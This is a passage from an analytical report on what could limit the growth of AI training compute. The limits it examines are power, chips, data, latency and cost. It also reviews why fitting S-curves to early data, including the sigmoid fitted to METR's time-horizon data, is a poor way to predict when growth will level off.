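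On 21 September, Abbott added a separate, open-ended pause on environmental permits, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). That pause ended in mid-November, but the pause on grid connections apparently continued, since National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December. ERCOT has responses from 93% of the 465 projects it asked about community impacts, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

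The connection pause could outlast the audit. CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says* reports that Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on data centres once she takes office in January.

The 474 GW greatly overstates what developers will build. When ERCOT sorted projects in September, it conditionally placed 204 (66.4 GW) in its top tier and 158 (127.9 GW) in a second tier. It excluded another 373 (302.2 GW) from Batch Zero. But the top tier alone equals nearly three quarters of the state's record demand, so serving even those projects would require a large expansion of the Texas grid.

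A temporary pause delays growth but doesn't lower its limit. If a site's power capacity would otherwise double every ten months, a four-month delay leaves it with about 24% less at any later date. Developers can reduce the loss by building in other states or generating their own electricity. Texas regulators have proposed a standard contract that would make large users pay the full cost of their connection facilities. That would make power more expensive, but it might discourage speculative requests and shorten the queue for everyone else.

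### Chips and memory

Epoch AI based its chip estimate on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which already limited production in 2024. It assumed that AI chip production would grow by 30–100% a year, and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. The total computing power of the chips produced would then multiply by 1.9 to 2.9 each year. Since 2024, it has multiplied by about 2.5 each year, which is in the upper half of that range.

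Epoch's median estimate was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training in 2030, after allowing for the chips used by rival labs and those that serve customers. That would be enough for a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. If TSMC used all its most advanced production lines for AI chips from 2024 onwards, the largest run could use between 1 × 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

The number of chips needed also depends on how long the run lasts. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs 20 million H100-equivalents for nine and a half months, or 96 million for two months. If additions to the world stock keep growing 2.5 times a year and nobody retires any chips, the stock will reach about 850 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The two-month run would need 11% of that stock, about the share that OpenAI used for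 all purposes at the end of 2025. That would be difficult but possible for one developer.

Packaging capacity has grown quickly when TSMC has invested in it. TSMC could package about 14,000–15,000 wafers a month for AI chips in December 2023 and planned to reach 33,000–35,000 a year later. Output from individual suppliers can rise even faster. The total computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by 65%, and a shift to more powerful chips accounted for the rest.

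Memory is harder to assess. In 2024, makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had already sold nearly all their production until 2026, and much of their growth came from converting lines that made ordinary memory. One forecast had HBM production growing 45% a year until 2028. If each unit of computing power needed a fixed amount of HBM, computing power could have grown no faster than that, but manufacturers achieved far more. Either HBM production grew faster than forecast or chips now do more computing with each gigabyte. Federal Reserve economists found that memory has become more expensive, which suggests that supply is still tight.

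The limit on chips also varies by country. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Data

The Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, says that a developer gets the best result from a given amount of compute by using about 20 training tokens per parameter. With D tokens, the model should therefore have D/20 parameters. At six operations per parameter for each token, this gives

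training compute = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Training compute grows with the square of the amount of data, so a run with 100 times as much compute needs only ten times as much data. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens, around 30 times the largest known training set in 2024. By this formula, that many tokens would support a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. If compute grows fourfold a year, training runs would reach that size in about five years.

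Images and video could extend the supply of training data. Epoch counted roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet and assumed that each image or second of video was worth 22 tokens of text. That adds about 400 trillion tokens. The estimate is very rough, since plausible values for each image or second range from 2 to 290 tokens. It is also unclear whether training on more video would make a model much better at reasoning.

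Epoch's high estimate of the available data rests on generous assumptions at every step. It starts with 6 quadrillion text and visual tokens, doubles them by 2030, discards 80% as low quality and reuses the rest ten times. The resulting token count is about 60 times the low estimate. The compute that the data could support grows with the square of the token count, so this gap accounts for most of the wide range in Epoch's compute estimates.

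Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that the data used to train language models had grown 2.7 times a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, data would only need to double each year if compute grew fourfold a year. Many developers train smaller models on more data than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 2.7 times a year, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would reach 500 trillion in about three and a half years.

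Models can also generate their own training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one, as with code that has to pass a test. During its reasoning training, DeepSeek's R1 model generated trillions of tokens from only tens of millions of tokens of human problems and answers. OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day for users in early 2024, or about 37 trillion a year, though not all of that text would be worth training on.

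Developers can generate training data when text runs short, but this takes more compute. Epoch estimated in 2024 that generating good enough data for a model could take as much compute as training it, which would double the total. Repeated training on generated text could also make models worse, and nobody knows how far the method extends to subjects where answers are hard to check. If it works broadly, data will not limit training before 2030, but otherwise a shortage of data could limit training even with plenty of chips and power.

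### The latency wall

A training run processes data in batches and must finish one batch before starting the next, because each batch changes the model. Within a batch, the data must pass through the model's layers in order, then back again. Adding chips lets a developer process more data in parallel, but it doesn't remove the delays between these steps.

Epoch AI estimated that each layer requires at least eight matrix multiplications per batch, counting the forward and backward passes. On present hardware, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including communication between chips in the same server, so a layer takes about 110 microseconds. Epoch rounded this up to 120 and calculated that the largest model anyone could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters. By the Chinchilla rule, that model would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 233 million batches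 of 60 million tokens. To finish in nine months, each batch could take only a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds each. The run would total 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

Each layer of such a model would be too large for a single server to handle. Signals between servers are slower and raise the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Larger batches would raise the limit again, because the run would need fewer of them. But beyond the critical batch size, making batches larger adds little progress per step. Epoch guessed that this size grows with the model, which would allow runs of up to 1 × 10^32 FLOP.

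Erdil (2024) placed the latency wall at 2 × 10^31 FLOP, within Epoch's range, but expected difficulties to begin at 2 × 10^28. That is only 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and training runs that grow fourfold a year would reach it in early 2028. Bigger batches and better networks could let runs grow larger before the difficulties begin. Latency is partly an engineering problem, since physics fixes only the travel time of the signals.

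### How long a training run can last

Developers have trained larger models partly by training them for longer. Frontier language-model runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Since 2020, training compute has grown 4.8 times a year, and longer runs account for about a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.4 times a year.

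The best length for a run depends on how fast chips and methods improve. Suppose a model must be finished on a fixed date, its run lasts L years, and the developer can't change its chips or methods after the start. If chips and methods together improve by a factor p each year, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

L × p^(−L)

which is largest when L = 1/ln p. With Epoch's estimates of threefold yearly progress in methods and 1.35-fold in hardware, p is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch reaches the same figure, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On its trend, runs reach that length in May 2027, although the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

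A year-long training run would be the best choice only if progress slowed to about 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical maximum and estimates that runs will reach it around 2029. It gives two ranges for the date, 2026 to 2036 and February 2028 to November 2030, so the 2029 estimate deserves little weight.

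Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cited reports that frontier runs had settled at about two months. Developers that want to release models frequently have another reason to keep runs short. If two months is now normal, the resulting slowdown in compute growth has already happened, and a developer could still get a one-time, roughly fourfold increase in compute by extending a run to 8.6 months.

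### Construction lead times

Larger projects take longer to prepare. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated the delay between deciding on an investment and being able to use it.

| Investment by one developer | Main step | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about 6 months |
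| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

The essay's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the delay. Investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold increase at once, so they spend in stages and check the returns before committing more. As each stage takes longer to build, they wait longer for evidence that the next is worthwhile.

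OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when the essay appeared, and this was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. The essay's forecast is that longer lead times will delay this to about 2035. A trillion dollars is 67 times the starting amount, or slightly less than two tenfold increases. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would therefore delay the cluster by less than two years. The essay's delay of about five years depends on lead-time delays accumulating from one stage to the next.

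That assumption has since looked doubtful. Companies have committed to new sites before earlier ones were earning anything, and OpenAI's compute bill is tripling each year. Construction has also been faster than the essay's forecast. By November 2026, the largest AI data centres were taking less than two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI. The essay's forecast for Meta's Hyperion site was late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's later timeline has it running by January 2028.

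The size of the effect is uncertain even within the essay, which first estimates that a tenfold increase adds about a year, then suggests it might add only four months instead of eight. The case for a delay is strongest for chip factories. A factory that takes four or five years to build can't supply many chips in 2030 unless construction has already started, so a sudden rise in demand would have to be met mainly by existing plants.

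### The energy floor

Power limits would matter less if chips needed much less energy for each operation. Physics sets a minimum. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so each operation uses about 3.5 × 10^−13 joules. That is about 120 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But a multiplication erases many bits, and if it erases 1,000, the chip uses about 120,000 times the minimum.

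Ordinary silicon chips will stop improving well before they reach that floor, because their transistors and wires need enough energy to carry a reliable signal. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that such chips could eventually perform about 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times as many as the processors of the time. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites their work to support a more cautious estimate, an improvement of at least 50 times.

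Chips used for AI training became about 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year from 2010 to 2024. At that pace, a 50-fold improvement takes 16 years and a 200-fold improvement takes 21. The minimum energy a chip needs per operation is therefore unlikely to stop growth this decade. Once efficiency stops improving, though, every increase in compute will need a proportional increase in electricity.

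Even the most efficient possible silicon chips could not sustain the present rate of growth for long. The world uses about 23,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If chips at the limit Ho and his colleagues estimated used all of it for one year-long training run, they would perform about 4 × 10^35 operations. If training compute quadrupled each year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that total in 15 years, around 2040. Chips at Landauer's floor, assuming each operation erases 1,000 bits, could do 74 times as much with the same electricity, but that would allow only three more years of growth.

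## Why early data do not show when growth will bend

Money, power, chips and data set limits at very different levels, and estimating any one of them takes a good deal of guesswork. For at least a century, forecasters have tried the simpler method of fitting an S-curve to the growth so far to predict where it will stop. The results have been poor unless growth had already slowed visibly, and by then a forecast is much less useful.

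Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why. They write growth under any kind of limit as

dN/dt = r × H(N) × N

The damping function, H, equals 1 when N is close to zero and falls to 0 as N reaches the ceiling, K. The logistic equation is the special case H = 1 − N/K. While N is small, H is usually close to 1 whatever its shape, so early measurements can be used to estimate r but provide very little information about H, including the value of N at which it reaches 0, which is the ceiling.

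A logistic curve has only three unknowns, the growth rate r, the ceiling K and the date of the inflection point, so three exact measurements are enough to calculate it. But this works only if the measurements contain no errors and growth really slows along a logistic curve. Without evidence that it does, the calculated ceiling is precise only because the curve's shape was assumed.

### Different ceilings, identical early growth

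The simplest example in the paper is H = min(1, 2 − 2N/K). Growth is undamped, and so exactly exponential, until N reaches half the ceiling K. H then falls in a straight line to zero. Even an unlimited number of perfect measurements below K/2 could not distinguish one ceiling from another. There is also no gradual slowdown to serve as a warning, because the yearly additions stop rising as soon as damping begins.

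The table applies this function to the world's compute stock. The stock starts at the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 and grows 2.6 times a year. The ceilings are hypothetical, and the table gives the stock in millions of H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Ceiling of 100 million | Ceiling of 200 million | Ceiling of 1 billion | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
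| 2025 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2026 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 2027 | 88 | 129 | 135 | 135 |
| 2028 | 98 | 185 | 352 | 352 |
| 2029 | 100 | 198 | 770 | 914 |

At the end of 2026, the stock is the same in all four cases. A year later, the case with the lowest ceiling is easy to identify, but the other three figures are still within 5% of one another, too close to tell apart with current estimates. There would probably be more warning of a real limit, because prices would rise first.

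Even data that reach the inflection point do not show where the ceiling is or how fast growth will approach it. Suppose damping has been exactly logistic up to N = 0.5, with H falling by one unit for each unit of N. If H keeps falling at that rate, the ceiling is 1. If it then falls three times as fast, the ceiling is 0.67. Sandberg and colleagues plot several such curves, which are identical up to the inflection point and then diverge, as well as curves that approach the same ceiling at very different speeds.

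Early growth and later damping can come from different groups of people, and early data then contain no information about the later group. In one of the paper's simulated epidemics, group A makes up 10% of the population and group B the other 90%. In the first version, 30% of A and 80% of B are immune, and everyone who catches the disease becomes infectious after a day. In the second version, 10% of A and nobody in B is immune, but members of B take ten days to become infectious. The case counts are the same for about 18 days and then diverge. The disease can infect at most 25% of the population in the first version and 99% in the second.

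Hyperscalers likewise paid for most of the growth in their AI spending from 2023 to 2025 with their own cash, so that growth is poor evidence of how much lenders and shareholders will provide.

### Tests on simulated data

Measurement errors can hide the ceiling even when growth is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues generated five data points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, all before the inflection point, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. They estimated the ceiling with Bayesian methods, initially treating every value from 0 to 2 as equally likely. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate.

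Those averages are less impressive than they look, because the middle of the allowed range is 1 and an analyst with no data would have been right by guessing the midpoint. As the paper points out, the average of 500 trials also doesn't show how uncertain each one is.

Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* describes a similar test without a preset range. He generated 16 points from a logistic curve, added errors of the same size, and used standard curve-fitting software to estimate the ceiling.

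| Data extend up to | Fitted ceiling (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 12% of the ceiling | no answer |
| 50% of the ceiling | no answer |
| 88% of the ceiling | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 95% of the ceiling | 0.90 to 1.18 |

In the first two cases, the software could not find an answer, even with more data points of the same kind. With data up to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates still differed by a factor of two.

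When software does return an answer from early data, it tends to place the inflection point close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it progressed. The estimated inflection date moved with the forecast date until the real inflection, around day 20. On a logistic curve, an inflection point near the present implies a ceiling of about twice the current level. A few low readings at the end of a series are enough to produce this result, because a bend near the present fits them well and there are no later data to contradict it.

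The paper suggests treating such an estimate as a lower bound on the ceiling when damping starts gently, and as an upper bound when damping takes hold while N is still small. Choosing between the two requires already knowing something about the damping. Once growth has passed the inflection point, new data improve the estimate of the ceiling but reveal little about the initial growth rate.

### How long damping could stay hidden in AI data

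Both tests use errors of a fixed size, which are much larger than the smallest values. Errors in AI data are closer to a fixed percentage, so early measurements are more useful than in the tests. Even so, growth could be very close to a ceiling before anyone detected it.

Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows 5 times a year has a 90% interval from 4 to 6. Measured in logarithms, that is about 12% either way. A logistic growth rate has fallen by 12% when N is about an eighth of K. Training compute would then still be growing 4.1 times a year, which is within the interval. Undamped growth would cover the remaining factor of eight in

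ln 8 / ln 5 = 1.3 years

Logistic growth would pass its inflection point after 1.2 years and reach 90% of its ceiling after 2.6 years. The slowdown could therefore stay within the margin of error until little more than a year before the inflection point.

This calculation is generous, because it assumes that the interval applies to growth at this moment. It actually applies to the trend since 2020, and an average over several years responds slowly to a recent change. If the starting level is a negligible share of the ceiling, the average yearly growth factor over T years on a logistic curve is

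g × (1 − N/K)^(1/T)

where g is the growth factor without damping and N/K is the share of the ceiling reached at the end. With g = 5 and T = 6, the average does not fall to 4 until N/K is 74%. Training compute could be well past its inflection point while its six-year average was still inside the interval.

A growth estimate from a shorter period responds faster to a slowdown but is less precise. For February 2022 to May 2024, the lower end of Epoch's interval for the logarithmic growth rate is 73% below the central estimate. Those data therefore could not have ruled out a slowdown as large as the one logistic growth undergoes by the time it reaches nearly three quarters of its ceiling.

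Slowdowns are hard to date even in hindsight. Earlier research had found that growth slowed after 2016 or 2017. When Epoch AI looked for a slowdown among frontier models, it could only place the change between October 2016 and August 2019, a range of almost three years.

Epoch AI found no statistically significant slowdown in the growth of quarterly chip sales since 2024, but this result is compatible with both steady exponential growth and a ceiling only eight times the current level. If sales were following a logistic curve and had just reached an eighth of their ceiling, their growth would have slowed since early 2024 from about 2.5 times a year to 2.2. Such a small change is hard to detect in quarterly data, especially when one supplier's shipments can double from one quarter to the next.

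A statistically significant slowdown would not have revealed a ceiling either. When the surge of 2023 ended, the logarithmic growth rate of quarterly sales halved. On a logistic curve, that rate halves when sales reach half their ceiling, so an analyst who assumed such a curve would have expected sales to double at most. They have grown about tenfold since the start of 2024.

Sales of one chip can also level off like the top of an S-curve while the total computing power sold keeps growing, because buyers switch to newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's quarterly sales of H100 and H200 chips rose from about 6,000 in the third quarter of 2022 to 791,000 two years later, then fell to 681,000 in the final quarter of 2024. In that final quarter, Nvidia also sold about 201,000 of its new B200 chips, each more than twice as powerful as an H100. Counting all three models, the computing power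 it sold rose by roughly 40% from the previous quarter. By the end of 2025, buyers were spending $32 billion a quarter on the later GB300 and only $0.6 billion on the H100 and H200, according to Epoch AI.

One product's limit is therefore a poor guide to the total when a replacement is ready. But replacements don't always arrive in time, and the wait can be long.

### Ceilings that proved too low, and one trend that stopped

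In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States. They found the curve's three unknowns by making it pass exactly through the census counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910. Its inflection point was in 1914 and its ceiling was 197 million, a little over twice the population in 1910.

The curve predicted a population of 122.4 million for 1930, and the census counted 122.8 million. Its forecast for 1950 was still within 2%. But by 1970 the population was 203 million, above the ceiling, and in 2020 it was 331 million. A higher birth rate after the Second World War and later immigration had changed the conditions that the curve assumed would continue. Thirty years of accurate forecasts were little evidence that the ceiling was right.

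Oil forecasts went wrong in a similar way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, but shale drilling raised it above that peak in 2018. World production was still rising in 2000.

Conditions have less time to change during an epidemic, yet sigmoid forecasts of Covid-19 were also far too low. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020, cited by Sandberg and colleagues, predicted that infections would peak in late October at a worldwide total of 14.12 million. The eventual count was more than ten times higher.

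Official solar scenarios have also been too low, though they were not made by fitting a sigmoid. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares actual installations with the scenarios in the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. In edition after edition, the scenarios show annual installations leveling off soon after publication, but actual installations kept rising. Annual installations worldwide grew from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 600 gigawatts in 2024, an average of 29% a year.

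The agency can partly defend its main scenarios because they show what would happen under policies that governments have already adopted or announced, and it does not present them as forecasts. Installations also barely rose in 2012 and 2018, so growth was less regular than Alexander suggests when he writes that it continues at the same rate every year. Still, the scenarios came from a detailed model of the energy system, so knowing more about a process doesn't guarantee a better forecast of when its growth will slow.

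All these forecasts expected growth to end too soon or at too low a level. Extrapolation can fail just as badly in the opposite direction, as Alexander's own example of the airspeed record shows. A British jet reached 976 km/h in 1945, and an American SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h in 1976, a record that still stands. Between those two flights, the record doubled about every 17 years on average. If that had continued, it would now be about 28,600 km/h, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

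Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each reached a limit, but a better engine had always taken over until speed records stopped rising. Alexander attributes the stop to a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything faster. A curve fitted to the earlier records could not have shown when governments would lose interest.

### The sigmoid fitted to METR's data

The most disputed recent case is growth in AI models' capabilities, which need not slow at the same time as growth in the compute used to train them. The research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's 2025 study found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every seven months since 2019.

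Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the same series in February 2026. They concluded that its inflection point was already in the past, on 6 June 2025. Their curve was

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. They chose γ, δ₁ and δ₂ to minimize the squared errors across 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

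METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10% error counted equally for every model. Ge and colleagues used squared errors in minutes, so a 10% error on a 200-minute horizon counted 25 times as much as a 100% error on a 4-minute one. Recent models therefore have the most influence on the result, but only three of the 15 models (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) came out after the estimated inflection date.

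The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, equivalent to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the sigmoid has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid's parameters to minimise the same error they used to compare the curves. They acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

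They also proposed a second model, in which an AI system's ability is the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. They estimated that the first sigmoid passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. If one component speeds up as the other levels off, their product can look exponential for longer than either does alone. In this model, growth ends unless another breakthrough follows reasoning.

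Ge and colleagues say that they are not offering a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that data alone cannot rule out either possibility. Yet they also conclude that the increase in capabilities "is not exponential" and is instead levelling off or possibly linear. The evidence supports their caveats much better than this conclusion.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) argued that the models OpenAI and Anthropic released on the day the preprint appeared effectively debunked it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a revised set of tasks, estimated time horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February.

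That score is very hard to reconcile with the first sigmoid. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated inflection, so if it lies near the curve, the ceiling is less than twice its score of 214 minutes on METR's newer scale, or below about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well above even the trend that Ge and colleagues were disputing. At that trend's rate of doubling every seven months, scores would have risen from GPT-5's 214 minutes to only about 6.5 hours by February.

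The exact scores are less certain than the direction. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. It has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it reported "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time, so measuring it requires tasks long enough for the model to fail. Of the 170 tasks in the original study, 66 were short, and the research-engineering tasks took an expert about eight hours each. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, its estimated time horizon depends on extrapolation.

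The newer scores don't show that growth is exponential, either. The two-sigmoid model follows METR's original projection until about July 2026 and only then flattens. By that time the leading models were at the limit of what METR could measure, so the predicted flattening is much harder to test.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

In his May essay, Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually ends, but he objects when people use this fact to dismiss forecasts of AI progress without saying when the trend will end. He argues that anyone who expects AI to stop improving before a particular level should either model what drives the trend or explain why they reject a default estimate.

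He proposes Lindy's law as the default: a trend of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI scaling to 2019, so by this rule it would probably last about seven more years. He gives a 22% chance that it will last less than two more years.

That figure follows from a simple formula. If a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within another s years is

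P = s/(t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, P is 2/9, or 22%. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the formula in 1993 by assuming that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the trend's lifetime. A seven-year-old trend has less than two years left if the observer arrived in the last 2/9 of its lifetime, and the chance of that is 2/9. The total duration then follows a Pareto distribution, in which very long durations are rare but not negligible. Alexander makes the same assumption but admits he doesn't know what it means for AI.

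Gott's formula gives a median of seven more years, so the trend is equally likely to end before or after that point. The average is infinite under this distribution, although Alexander calls seven years the average. The formula gives a 95% chance that a seven-year-old trend will last between about two more months and 273 more years.

The estimated chance that the trend will end within two years depends on which of three reasonable starting dates is used. Training compute has grown at roughly its present rate since 2010, and counting from then lowers the chance to 11%. New computing capacity has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year only since early 2024, and counting from then raises the chance to 41%.

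The rule also applies to how long growth lasts, not how high it rises. Sandberg and colleagues note that a quantity on an S-curve spends most of its time near zero or near the ceiling, so an observer is unlikely to find it halfway up. Alexander's argument therefore does not imply that AI compute will roughly double before levelling off.

A more basic objection is that people usually know something about the process. Sandberg and colleagues cite critiques of the rule by the physicist Carlton Caves, who challenged Gott to bet on whether old dogs would live to twice their current age. The rule gives any dog a 50% chance, but anyone who knows how long dogs live would expect nearly all the old ones to die before then.

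Alexander largely agrees. He says the best way to forecast a process is to understand it, and he offers the rule only for when forecasters are really ignorant of the process. He also says that forecasters who have studied data centres and algorithms expect scaling to continue for a few more years.

For AI spending, known limits should override the rule. Hyperscaler capex has grown about 70% a year for roughly three and a half years, so the rule implies a 50% chance that this growth will last at least as long again. It also implies a 27% chance that the growth will last more than another 9.6 years, by which time AI spending would exceed world output.

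The calculation can include a limit by excluding every duration beyond it and increasing the other probabilities in proportion. If growth must end before AI spending reaches 100% of world output, the median remaining time falls from 3.5 years to 2.0. If it must end before spending reaches 10% of output, the median falls to 1.4 years. Both results assume that the present is a random moment in the trend's lifetime. Evidence about order books, construction schedules and borrowing could raise or lower either estimate.

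## How forecasts of the end of compute growth turned out

Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers used limits on money and chips to forecast when the growth of training compute would have to end. They started from a trend much steeper than today's. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. It grew more than 300,000-fold in the about five years between AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. Under Moore's law, the rule that a chip's computing power doubles about every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold.

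OpenAI first put the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to a copy of the text kept by the research group AI Impacts, and the early replies use that figure. OpenAI chose a small sample of fairly well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and for which enough information had been disclosed to estimate that compute.

### Two early replies

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford such growth. His method needs the cost of the largest experiment, the most that anyone would pay for one, and the time it takes for costs to rise tenfold:

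years left = log₁₀(maximum cost / present cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of a given amount of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he concluded that costs were rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The dates in the table are counted from October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero.

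| Who pays | Maximum for one experiment | Years left | Trend ends by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google | 3.7–4.6 | mid-2021 to mid-2022 |
| The US government | $200 billion, or 1% of GDP | 4.9–6.0 | late 2022 to late 2023 |
| The US government, with new chips that make compute 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 8.2–10.2 | early 2026 to late 2027 |

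A mistake in Carey's footnotes makes these times slightly too long. He used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases in compute per year, but it is the number of years per tenfold increase. With the correct figure, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and the dates in the first two rows become three to six months earlier.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. Carey called this bold because he estimated that private companies would stop keeping up with the trend before then. He described his figures as upper bounds and said that growth could stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than people expected.

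Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, thought that OpenAI's finding of rapid compute growth was bad news for AI progress. If the progress people had already seen had taken far more compute than they realised, each increase in compute had achieved less than they thought. Growth that fast was also less sustainable. He therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, barring major changes, and people to be disappointed by how far AI had come by then. He noted that observers in other fields nearly always treat rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that their spending grows exponentially while the flow of new drugs stays level.

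*On AI and Compute*, an online essay from March 2019, disputed the first half of this argument. It argued that nobody can measure an AI system's capabilities precisely, so the discovery that systems used more compute might mean they were more capable than people had thought. The essay agreed that the trend would end soon and predicted it would last about two and a half more years.

### Lohn and Musser's projection

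*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, added dates to the same argument. It measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each equal to 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

The forecast based its costs on Google's cloud prices. A TPU v3 chip rented there and running at its advertised top speed would take 57 hours to complete one petaFLOPS-day, at a cost of about $450. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, which would cost $1.65 million at that price. If the trend continued, the largest model by the end of 2021 would use just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million.

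Lohn and Musser then extended the trend line, assuming at first that the price of compute would stay constant and that buyers could get as many chips as they could pay for.

| Point of comparison | Cost | Date the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, by their figure | $450 billion | October 2024 |
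| US GDP, with compute prices constant | all US output | June 2026 |
| US GDP, with compute per dollar doubling every four years | all US output | November 2026 |
| US GDP, with compute per dollar doubling every two years | all US output | May 2027 |

Falling compute prices make little difference because compute per dollar grows much more slowly than the amount of compute used. If the compute used doubles every 3.4 months and compute per dollar doubles every 24 months, the cost doubles every 1/(1/3.4 − 1/24) = 4.0 months. Even if compute per dollar doubled every year, one model would cost more than US GDP by the end of the decade.

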